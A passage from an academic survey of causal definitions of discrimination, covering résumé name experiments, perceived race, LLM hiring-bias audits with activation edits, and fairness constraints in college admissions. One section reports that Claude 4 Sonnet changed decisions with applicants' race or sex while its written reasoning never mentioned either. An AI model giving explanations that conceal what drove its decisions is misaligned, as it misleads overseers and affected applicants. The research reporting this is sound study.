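Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effects of perceived race and sex rather than those of the traits themselves. This fits the principle "no causation without manipulation", which Rubin helped coin, because an experimenter can change what employers perceive by choosing which name they see.

If race affects people from birth, their education and work history are partly results of their race, so comparing only equally qualified applicants removes some of the effect we want to measure. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. We can avoid it by treating the employer's first perception of the applicant's race as the start of the treatment, because the qualifications came earlier and we can hold them fixed.

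The best-known experiment of this kind predates the proposal. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, office administration and customer service. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random had a black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a white-sounding name, such as Greg Baker.

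They took the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing names much more common in one group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped any that people did not readily link to the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively black names in the records, but many people do not recognize them as such.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black-sounding names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

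Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version. They sent about 84,000 applications to 108 very large companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with black-sounding names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

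These experiments avoid most of the assumptions in earlier sections. Names are assigned at random, so no hidden factor can explain the gap, and nobody has to imagine Jamal's life as a white man. But the experiments measure only averages, because no employer received the same résumé under two names. We cannot tell which rejected applicants would have got a call under another name.

### What else a name conveys

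A name may also suggest how rich someone's parents were, so employers might be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that employers distinguished between names within the same race and sex.

Both checks compare names within a race, which limits what they can rule out. Suppose every black-sounding name makes employers guess, about equally often, that the applicant grew up poor. Callback rates would then be the same for Lakisha and Tanisha, even if the guess about class accounted for the whole gap between black-sounding and white-sounding names.

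Bertrand and Mullainathan make a better argument from the addresses they assigned at random. An address in a richer neighbourhood should reassure an employer who worries about class, so it should help black applicants more than white applicants. Such addresses raised callbacks, but no more for black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

Kline and colleagues add that the employer's reason may not matter legally. An employer who infers from a black-sounding name that the applicant is black, and therefore expects a less productive worker, is still treating people differently because of race. This seems right, but it applies only to guesses the employer makes because of the applicant's race. If employers would react the same way to a white-sounding name that suggested poverty, the experiment has partly measured class prejudice.

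Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that we should expect a name to signal several things at once because race has many parts. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among them. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but researchers can study parts of it. Sen and Wasow recommend two designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name. The other measures the effect of one element that can vary within a racial group.

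With random addresses, we can measure the effect of neighbourhood, one of the sticks, among black applicants without changing anyone's race. But a better address helped white applicants just as much, so it is not obvious that its effect is an effect of race. The main weakness of the idea is that it gives no criterion for what makes a stick part of the bundle. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, also doubted that such experiments change even a part of race, and thought they change the conditions under which people encounter it.

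Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives an account closer to Pepinsky's suspicion. He regards the name as a signal of race, not a part of it. Let C be the category, S the signal and Y the outcome. The experimenter changes S from the value it normally has when C is "black" to the value it would have if C were "white", and checks whether Y changes.

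Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The listing is false, yet the test is informative because listings are usually accurate. Similarly, an invented applicant has no race, but employers respond to the name because names outside the experiment carry information about race. It therefore made sense to drop the names Maurice and Jerome, which are poor signals of race even though they are common among black men.

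The account also covers studies in which nobody changes a signal directly. One study of traffic stops compared drivers stopped by day with those stopped at night, when darkness made a driver's race harder for officers to see. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using that signal.

Weinberger's account oddly implies that an employer who turns away a white applicant after mistaking him for black has not discriminated against him by race, because the signal of his race was wrong. Greiner and Rubin's account considers only what the employer perceived, so it counts this as discrimination, which seems to me the better answer.

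Signal manipulation works best when there are few signals to change. It is easier with résumés, because the experimenter controls everything the employer sees. Weinberger describes a harder case, a play that re-enacted a 2016 American presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people may expect women to smile more than men, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. If we adjust smiling because it means something different in a man, it is hard to say which other gestures we should adjust too. Weinberger concludes that in such cases the effect of sex may have no clear causal meaning.

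### Whether the perception can be separated from the rest

In their 2024 paper on perceiving race, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the difficulty remains even when researchers try to vary the perception of race instead of race itself. Researchers claim to hold everything else fixed, but they seldom specify what a perception of race includes. Other studies have found that black-sounding names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's class and criminal record.

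Suppose employers call back 10% of applicants with white-sounding names and 7% of those with black-sounding names. A researcher then adds a line to every résumé showing that the applicant's parents are doctors, and the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1. Two interpretations fit these callback rates equally well. If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, the effect of perceived race was 3 points, and the added line hid most of it. If they are not, the effect was 1 point, and the original experiment exaggerated it.

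Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also deny that the added line would make the two applicants alike. Their example is a pair of suspects, one black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly black part of Brooklyn. The files list the same location, but a prosecutor may find the black suspect's presence there ordinary and the white suspect's surprising, so matching the suspects on location can make them differ in another way.

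Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the general point with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. If she has a pointed hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. If she has neither, they see someone waving a branch and talking to herself. The hat and warts change how people interpret the stick and the words, as well as the woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works this way, which extends their constitutive objection from what race is to how people perceive it.

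If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the phrase "the effect of perceived race" is less precise than it looks. But the hiring experiments still show that employers respond differently to the same résumé under different names, and they don't need to isolate a pure perception of race to show this. To call this discrimination, we must add the premise that an employer ought to treat those résumés alike, whatever the names suggest. Most people accept that premise for hiring, and American law broadly does too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object only to leaving it unstated, and do not dispute the conclusions drawn from much of this work, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

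The premise is less secure where discrimination has shaped the facts in a file. For example, a prosecutor who treats identical arrest records identically passes on any bias in whom the police arrest. Weinberger accepts that his method cannot determine where race ends and class begins, and suggests that sociologists and historians are better placed to do so.

### Swapping names and editing representations in language models

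We can give a language model the same résumé twice under different names, but any human employer would notice the repetition. We can therefore observe the model's decision under each name, though its answers may also vary randomly.

Two early audits found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its racial and gender bias. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested a model on 116 short scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and Veldanda and colleagues tested models on real résumés with altered names.

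Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this result did not hold under more realistic instructions. They told models to avoid bias and asked whether to interview each applicant. With simple instructions, interview rates for black and white applicants differed by less than 2% in four open-weight models. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2% to 11%. With the same kind of detail, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6% to 9%.

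Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, the reverse of the racial gap among human employers. Some of the text added from Meta's careers page praised diversity, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

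The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models themselves. A neural network processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of thousands of numbers called activations. We can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The edit for race works as follows.

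1. Run the model on scenarios that signal a black person and on scenarios that signal a white person, and average the activations for each group.
2. Find the direction u that leads from one average to the other, after scaling each number by how much it normally varies.
3. Measure how far along u each average lies, and call the midpoint b.
4. For any new input with activations v, move the point along u until it reaches b.

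The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the averages for the two groups lie at 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1. An applicant at 2.6 and another at −0.8 both move to 1, and their positions in directions at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, in every layer and for every piece of text the model read.

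In the four open models, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. Scores on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which used a different method, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

This is the closest anyone has come to changing perceived race directly, since the résumé stays the same. It is evidence that the gap depends on the part of the model's internal state that the edit changes, which swapping names alone could not show. But moving every applicant to the midpoint is more like hiding race than changing it. A more direct test would leave a black-sounding name on the résumé, move the activations to the average for white applicants, and see whether the decision changes as it does when the name changes.

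We also need to know what the direction u represents. It captures any consistent difference between the two sets of scenarios, so if the model associates black-sounding names with poorer families, u may include class as well as race. The bundle-of-sticks problem could therefore recur inside the model, with several attributes combined in a single direction.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, stood for black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white, stood for white ones. The models favoured applicants linked to the black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though it was derived from scenarios that did not involve colleges. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race.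 That is plausible, but they acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region. If a model associates the names and colleges with the same family background, an edit that removed that background would produce the same result.

One could investigate this by comparing applicants of the same race from richer and poorer families to find a separate direction for class, then measuring how much it overlaps with u. If the overlap were large, someone would still have to decide whether it counted as part of race. The wider question of whether edits to activations reliably change one thing at a time also affects research on deception.

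Even a perfect edit would not show that the new decisions were fair. The measure is a difference in average interview rates, which can again hide effects on individuals. Some people would also argue that the original preference was partly justified, because an applicant who has faced more obstacles may have more ability than an equally qualified applicant who has faced fewer.

### Injustice before the decision

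Suppose bad schools leave 300 of 1,000 black applicants qualified for a job, compared with 600 of 1,000 white applicants. An employer hires everyone who is qualified and nobody else. Changing the names on the applications would not change any hiring decision, so the employer passes the test while hiring twice as many white applicants as black applicants.

Defenders of the approach accept this. Greiner (2007), in *Timing Is Everything*, writes that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before they first perceived a person's race. In employment law we usually are, because we don't normally hold employers responsible for discrimination by schools. But suppose a university spends less on women's sport and says in its defense that its female students are less interested. Greiner says that even if this is true, stereotypes probably shaped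 those interests, and we may want the university to help change them, in which case we cannot take them as given.

Weinberger makes a related point with a diagram in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. An employer's perception of race can stand in for race only on the direct route, because the applicant acquired her qualifications before the employer had heard of her. An experiment that varies applicants' names therefore measures only the direct route.

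Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think earlier injustice cannot be set aside even when studying a single decision. They discuss a 2022 study in which Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged black and white suspects at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and noted that they had not measured discrimination in arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that past discrimination affects what prosecutors think when they see a black suspect, as well as who gets arrested. This is a good reason to be careful about calling the charging decisions fair, but we can still ask whether prosecutors responded to race, and hold them responsible for that response alone.

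In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) suggest a different way to avoid intervening on race, which can take earlier disadvantages into account. Loftus also co-wrote "Counterfactual Fairness". The 2024 paper uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation in a causal model unchanged and vary the background factors instead.

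Maria scored 58 on the exam with a U of 8 and no preparatory course. In an ordinary counterfactual, her U stays at 8 and taking the course raises her score to 68. In a backtracking counterfactual, she scores 68 without having taken the course, so her U would have to be 18. Something else about her or her circumstances would have to be worth ten more points.

In richer models, many backgrounds could explain the imagined result, so the analyst has to specify how much weight to give each alternative background, U*, for someone whose actual background is U. The calculation has three steps.

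1. Use the facts about the person, together with the imagined result, to work out which pairs of U and U* are likely.
2. Average over the actual background U, which leaves a distribution for U* alone.
3. Run the original equations with U* to see what else would have been different.

None of these steps changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, so the method does not need modularity, the assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say race violates. The method could be used to imagine that Jamal were white and ask what earlier circumstances would have gone with that. Bynum and colleagues avoid this question too, by keeping a person's race as it is and asking what would explain a different decision.

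In their example, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group, and to members of the minority whose qualifications, X, are above a threshold. Say the threshold is 0. For a minority applicant, an offer goes only with an X above 0, while for a majority applicant it goes with any X at all. This violates what they call equality of counterfactual opportunity,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′)

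for every decision y and every pair of groups g and g′. S stands for the features that people could change, here their qualifications, and the asterisks mark imagined values. They also measure the effort a different decision would take. A minority applicant with an X of −1 has to gain a point to get an offer, whereas a majority applicant with the same X already has one.

The measure of effort can also reflect injustice that happened before the decision. Suppose a second employer ignores group membership and hires everyone whose X is above 0, but bad schools have lowered X by one point for every minority applicant, so X = U − 1 for them and X = U for everyone else. If two applicants, one from each group, both have a U of −0.5, the majority applicant has to gain half a point to reach the threshold and the minority applicant has to gain a point and a half. An experiment that changed the names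 on applications would detect no discrimination, because this employer ignores group membership.

To get this result, the analyst needs an equation for how schools affected X, which a name experiment does not require. The analyst also has to decide which features people can change and how hard each one is to change. Bynum and colleagues themselves ask whether a measure of qualifications reflects only what is morally relevant or also people's access to resources. If the analyst overlooks the schools and treats X as a measure of ability alone, the minority applicant above looks less able, and the extra point she needs no longer appears as a disadvantage.

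Because backtracking counterfactuals give up interventions, they describe what else would have been different if the decision had been different, but do not show whether race caused the actual decision. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether she would have got the job under another name still needs an experiment like Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

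## What causally fair decision rules do to the people they cover

Every definition so far restricts how a decision may depend on race or sex. In a 2022 paper, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that a college that obeyed such restrictions would usually end up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had. They argue that we should judge fairness rules by results of this kind.

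### Two families of causal definitions

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness belong to a family of definitions that limit how the protected attribute affects decisions. A second family compares groups, as the statistical criteria do, but accounts for how a decision can change the outcome. The same student might graduate from one college and drop out of another, so we can't classify applicants as graduates or dropouts without specifying which college admits them. Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss three definitions in this second family.

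- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if the college had admitted them.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who are alike in what would happen if it admitted them, what would happen if it rejected them, and any further features the analyst chooses.

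These three imagine a different decision about the same person, so they escape the objection that nobody can intervene on race or sex.

### The simulated college

The paper's main example is a simulated college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group, such as a racial minority that the college would like to admit in greater numbers. Members of this group have had fewer educational opportunities on average, which leaves them less prepared and lowers their scores on an admissions test. The college sees only race and test score. The average score is 60 in the majority and 51 in the target group.

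The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, 0 if not).

The number λ measures how much someone cares about diversity. Someone with λ = 1/4 values a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating as much as a majority applicant with a 75% chance. The stakeholders in the example are everyone whose preferences fit this formula for some λ of zero or more. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all these stakeholders strictly prefer the same alternative, and that alternative uses no more than the available places.

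Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy that each of the five definitions permits when λ = 1/4. All five policies were strongly Pareto dominated. Counterfactual fairness produced the most extreme result, as did a version of path-specific fairness that forbids only the route from race through educational opportunities to test score. Under both, the best permitted policy is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance, whatever their score.

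By an estimate from the paper's equations, about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted by lottery would graduate, and about 16,700 would come from the target group. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would admit the same number from the target group, but more than 38,000 of the students admitted would graduate. Stakeholders would prefer this policy whatever their λ, because λ multiplies the number admitted from the target group, which is the same under both policies.

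### Why exact fairness leads to a lottery

For the proof, suppose test scores are low, medium or high, and the college can set a different chance of admission for each combination of race and score.

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Say they are majority applicants with high scores, and their chance is 80%.
2. Imagine these same people as members of the target group. Perhaps 30% of them would still have scored high, 50% would have scored medium and 20% low. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance of admission to be 80% there too.
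3. Nobody has a chance above 80%, so the average can reach 80% only if target-group applicants have an 80% chance at all three scores.
4. Now take a majority applicant with a low score. As a member of the target group she would have an 80% chance whatever she scored, so her actual chance must also be 80%.
5. Everyone therefore has the same chance. With places for half the applicants, that chance can be at most 50%.

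The general theorem assumes that there are finitely many combinations of observed features, that all of them occur, and that fairness must hold among applicants who share every observed feature. Z stands for features that changing race would not affect. The key condition is that people with any given features could, as members of another group, have had any other combination of features with the same Z. A fair policy can then depend only on Z. If the college also knew applicants' ages, for example, it could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their scores.

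Kusner and colleagues' lemma also permits rules based on an applicant's background factors. But this college can't observe those factors. It has to infer them from race and score, and the proof applies to anything it computes from race and score.

### How a college can avoid the lottery

The proof fails if each applicant has only one possible counterfactual score. If belonging to the target group lowered every applicant's score by exactly eight points, the college could admit majority applicants who score above 60 and target-group applicants who score above 52. Changing an applicant's race would then not change the decision. The red car example worked the same way, because race shifted every driver's taste in cars by the same amount.

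The simulated college is only one term away from this case. Its test scores follow the equation

score = 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + 7 × luck.

Belonging to the target group lowers opportunity by one unit, which lowers preparation by one unit. If scores did not depend on the product of opportunity and preparation, everyone would lose exactly eight points and the college could use the scores. The product makes the loss vary from person to person. Among majority applicants, it averages nine points, with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

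Nilforoshan and colleagues expect effects to vary like this in reality, which seems right, since a bad school does not lower every pupil's marks by the same amount. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved a related result for rules that do not take the attribute itself as an input. If all variables are discrete and the causal model is picked at random, there is zero probability that such a rule can use anything the attribute affects. They give one exception, in which the attribute adds exactly two to a whole number and the rule depends only on whether the number is even.

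As with Maria's exam score, no experiment could show whether a college was one of the exceptions. A constant shift assumes that each person has the same background term whatever their group. Silva notes that the original paper used this assumption as an illustration, not as a general requirement.

However, the lottery also depends on requiring exact fairness at every score. Under the simulation's equations, the policy of admitting the top-scoring half of each group would have given only about 3% of applicants a different decision had their race been different. The policy isn't counterfactually fair, because applicants close to the cutoff could have nearly an even chance of a different decision, but it comes close for most people. A college with a λ of about 0.2 that ignored fairness criteria would also choose this policy.

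The same policy exactly satisfies a weaker requirement that conditions on fewer features, namely that the college's overall admission rate would stay the same if every applicant belonged to one group or the other. Half of all applicants would be above the relevant cutoff in either case, and there is no alternative that every stakeholder in the class would prefer. Kusner and colleagues reject requirements of this kind because an average can hide large effects on individuals, though in this example it hides very few.

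### Why almost every fair policy is dominated

The broader theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. Under the assumptions listed below, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants.

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.
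- Every group can include some applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, so no sizeable set of applicants is exactly tied.
- If the definition compares applicants who share certain features, those features take finitely many values. For path-specific fairness they must take at least two, which is why a condition on the overall admission rate can escape.

Under the first assumption, any policy that is not dominated must have a single cutoff for each group, so a college with two groups has two cutoffs to choose. Filling the available places fixes one of them. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across the two groups among applicants who would graduate, which fixes the other. It also requires equal rates among those who would not graduate, but the college has no cutoff left to adjust. The second equality could hold by luck, but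 a slight change in the applicants would break it.

The college has more to adjust when many applicants are tied at the cutoff and it has places for only some of them. If it also has other information that predicts who would graduate, it can admit different shares of the tied applicants until the rates match. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that fair and efficient policies can then exist across a range of distributions.

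Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can be efficient. But they prove that it is dominated in a common case, where graduation chances follow a certain family of bell-like curves and the target group's average is lower. In that case, rejected applicants from the target group would be less likely to graduate than other rejected applicants unless the college set a higher cutoff for the target group, and no stakeholder with a λ of zero or more would want that.

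The theorem does not specify how much better the alternative is. A policy that reduces the college's number of graduates by one in a million counts as strongly dominated, just as the lottery does. To find out whether a fairness rule does serious harm, one would have to calculate the loss for a particular institution.

### Judging a rule by its results or by how it treats people

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that colleges should choose the policy with the best expected results and include any preference for diversity in the utility function instead of adding a fairness constraint. This still requires causal reasoning, because a college has to estimate how admission would affect each applicant. The 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to statistical criteria such as equal false positive rates. It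 recommends treating algorithms as policy choices and facing their trade-offs openly. Legislators sometimes do the opposite. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required equal error rates from tools that assess defendants before trial.

One reply is that fairness limits how an institution may treat people, so a college shouldn't trade it for more graduates. Similarly, we think convicting an innocent person is wrong whether or not every stakeholder would prefer it. The utility function above adds up the value of the people admitted and doesn't depend on why the college admitted them. The class of stakeholders therefore excludes anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect an applicant's chances, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

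The Pareto comparison also leaves out the applicants. If the college replaced the lottery with cutoffs, half of them would go from a 50% chance of admission to none. Here "Pareto dominated" means only that people with certain preferences about admissions would approve of the change, not, as the term usually suggests, that nobody affected would lose from it.

In 2023, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so an American college could not admit the top half of each racial group. This is not a reason to prefer counterfactual fairness, which would also require the college with a constant eight-point gap to set a separate cutoff for each race.

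I think the reply succeeds against the general theorem but does not justify the lottery. Someone who cares about how a college treats applicants will probably also think it should consider their preparation. Silva accepts that a coin flip is counterfactually fair, because the criterion only limits what information a predictor may use and leaves its accuracy to other requirements. He also separates predictions from decisions, so a college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for students of a certain background. That is reasonable, but if the only evidence is a score that race affects in varying ways, a fair prediction cannot use the score either.

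Another reply is that choosing a utility already involves deciding which results are good. If poor schooling lowers some applicants' chances of graduating, a college that wants as many graduates as possible will be less likely to admit them. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives the example of an employer that values workers by the quality of their work multiplied by the hours they work. This employer has a reason to guess which applicants will later take parental leave. Such guessing is counterfactually fair if being a future parent has no effect on the application, even though EU law protects workers from unfavourable treatment for taking leave.

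Their solution is to correct the utility function. The analyst first names essential features, those that would be legitimate to use even if they were strongly correlated with the protected attribute. A utility function is fair if a decision-maker who knew those features could not do better by also knowing the attribute. In their own simulation of 100,000 college applicants, they treated the test score as essential and adjusted the bonus for the minority group until the utility function met this condition.

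| | Original utility | Corrected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The college loses 97 graduates and admits about 2,000 more minority students. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a principled way to set λ, which Nilforoshan and colleagues had called an arbitrary constant. The method stays on the efficient frontier, but setting λ now depends on a moral judgement about which features are essential. If Jørgensen and colleagues had chosen graduation instead of the test score, the original utility would have passed and the bonus would have been zero.

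*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) also accepts that the five causal definitions exclude the efficient policies. It proposes comparing a fairness measure with its value in a counterfactual baseline world, a standard that many efficient policies can meet.

It is often impossible for a policy to ensure both equal treatment and equal results. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers policies under which a person would have the same chance of a treatment, and the same expected outcome, whichever group they belonged to. Suppose a worker would earn $10 a day less as a member of group 1 than of group 0 without a training course, but $5 a day more with it. Her expected earnings would be the same in either group only if she had a two-thirds chance of being offered the course. If she would earn less as a member of group 1 with or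 without the course, no policy could equalize both her chance of being offered it and her expected earnings.

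## Whether causal criteria differ from statistical ones in practice

Researchers adopted causal definitions because two lenders with identical statistics could treat people very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the best-known of these definitions, counterfactual fairness, is basically equivalent to demographic parity, the simplest statistical criterion. Silva replies that neither condition implies the other in general. Each side is right under certain assumptions, some of which no experiment can check.

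### Why counterfactual fairness often implies demographic parity

Suppose a predictor is counterfactually fair, and people's background factors have the same distribution in groups 0 and 1. Counterfactual fairness means that the predictions for group 0 would have had the same distribution if everyone in it had belonged to group 1. Because background factors have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of the actual predictions for group 1. Both groups therefore get the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

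Kusner and colleagues had already called their definition "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity" in a supplement to the original paper. But the argument fails if the groups differ in something that the protected attribute A does not cause. Suppose a lender approves everyone over 30 and no one else, in a city where 60% of one ethnic group and 40% of another are over 30. The lender is counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's ethnicity would not change her age, yet its approval rates are 60% and 40%. The argument also does not cover path-specific fairness, which permits some effects of A.

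Where the argument applies, demographic parity is a quick test, because a predictor that fails it cannot be counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter ran this test on the law school data, comparing four groups defined by race and sex. The predictor based on inferred knowledge passed, but the one based on the part of each score that race and sex do not predict failed badly. If the second predictor's equations were right, that part would have the same distribution in every group, so the equations must be wrong.

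They also tried a much simpler method with no causal model. It ranks each student's ordinary prediction within the student's own group, then substitutes the prediction at that rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the predictor based on inferred knowledge. Silva doubts that their versions of the causal methods match the originals, so the comparison may be unfair to those methods.

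### Why demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter's converse has a short proof. It starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treats the predictor's output, U, as the person's background factor. The output has the same distribution in every group, so U is independent of group membership, A, as required. Because the predictor reports U, changing A cannot change its output, so it is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that the analyst is free to build the causal model here.

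Silva objects that naming a number does not make it a cause. For example, suppose U is the result of a fair coin toss, independent of A, and appears in each person's file. A program predicts U for people with A = 0 and 1 − U for people with A = 1.

| Coin | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a program predicts 1 or 0 for each person by flipping a fair coin, but reverses the result for one group. Half of each group gets a 1, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet if we change anyone's group and keep their coin flip the same, their prediction changes. The program would still count as fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's proof, which would treat its output as the background factor, even though the code shows that the output depends on both the coin and the group.

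Oddly, Rosenblatt and Witter count almost the same predictor as counterfactually fair in another proof. A coin decides whether a person is charming, and the predictor favours charming people if they are short and charmless people if they are tall. We can't tell from what we observe who is charming, so each person has a 50% chance of a good prediction at either height, and the definition requires only that these chances be equal. Fawkes and Evans prove that equal distributions guarantee an unchanged outcome for each individual only if the facts we condition on include the outcome itself. Once we know the prediction someone got, we can work out how their coin landed and see that a different height would have reversed the prediction.

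### Two equations that no experiment can tell apart

Anyone with access to the program in the table can discover the flip by running it twice, once with each value of A. We cannot do the same with a person's features. Suppose a second program ignores A and predicts whatever a feature X happens to be, and there are two theories about where X comes from:

X = U

X = U xor A,

where "xor" means that X is 1 if exactly one of U and A is 1. Nobody can observe U directly this time.

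If the first equation is true, A has no effect on X and the program is counterfactually fair. If the second is true, changing anyone's A would change their prediction, so the program is not counterfactually fair. But both equations imply that half of each group has X = 1. Even if we could randomly assign 500 people to each group, we would expect about 250 in each to have X = 1 under either equation. So we can't determine from observational or experimental data whether the program is counterfactually fair.

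The example of Maria's exam score raised the same problem, but here the verdict on fairness depends on it. The problem also arises outside fairness. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) uses a similar two-variable example to show that observations and experiments together can fail to determine a counterfactual.

There are also many possibilities between the two equations. Fawkes and Evans divide people into four types: those whose X is always 0, always 1, equal to A, or the opposite of A. If half of each group has X = 1, the share of people whose X depends on A could be anything from none to all. Only one of these infinitely many possibilities makes the second program counterfactually fair.

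The data can still set limits on the share of people whose outcome depends on group membership. If a program approves 10% of each group, at most 10% of people would be approved only as members of group 0, and at most 10% only as members of group 1. So group membership can decide the outcome for at most 20% of people. Silva thinks calculating such ranges is a promising direction for research.

He gives a version of the coin example for test scores. Suppose a predictor scores each student by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average, and the scores follow the same bell curve in both groups. The predictor then satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between students' scores and the scores they would have had in the other group. Students who score 2 would have scored 2ρ on average in the other group, so the predictor is counterfactually fair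 only if ρ is 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because no student has both scores.

Methods that translate scores between groups by rank, including Rosenblatt and Witter's simple one, are counterfactually fair only if everyone would have kept their rank in the other group. If group membership shifts everyone equally, as in the red car example, and the predictor is linear, demographic parity guarantees counterfactual fairness. Silva argues that these results depend on the causal assumption.

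The difference between the causal criterion and the statistical one therefore depends on an assumption that no data can check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" and recommended treating them as conjectures. Some conjectures are still more plausible than others. For X = U xor A to describe exam results, bad schools would have to make every failing pupil pass and every passing pupil fail, which nobody would believe. But we reject that equation because of what we know about schools, and we know much less about whether pupils would keep their exact rank.

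### Which statistic fits which causal story

Anthis and Veitch's *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* shows that different statistical criteria correspond to counterfactual fairness depending on how the records came about. It assumes that A has no real effect on the outcome, so any association between the two comes from how people collected the data. Each of three kinds of distortion leads to a different criterion. The numbers below are invented.

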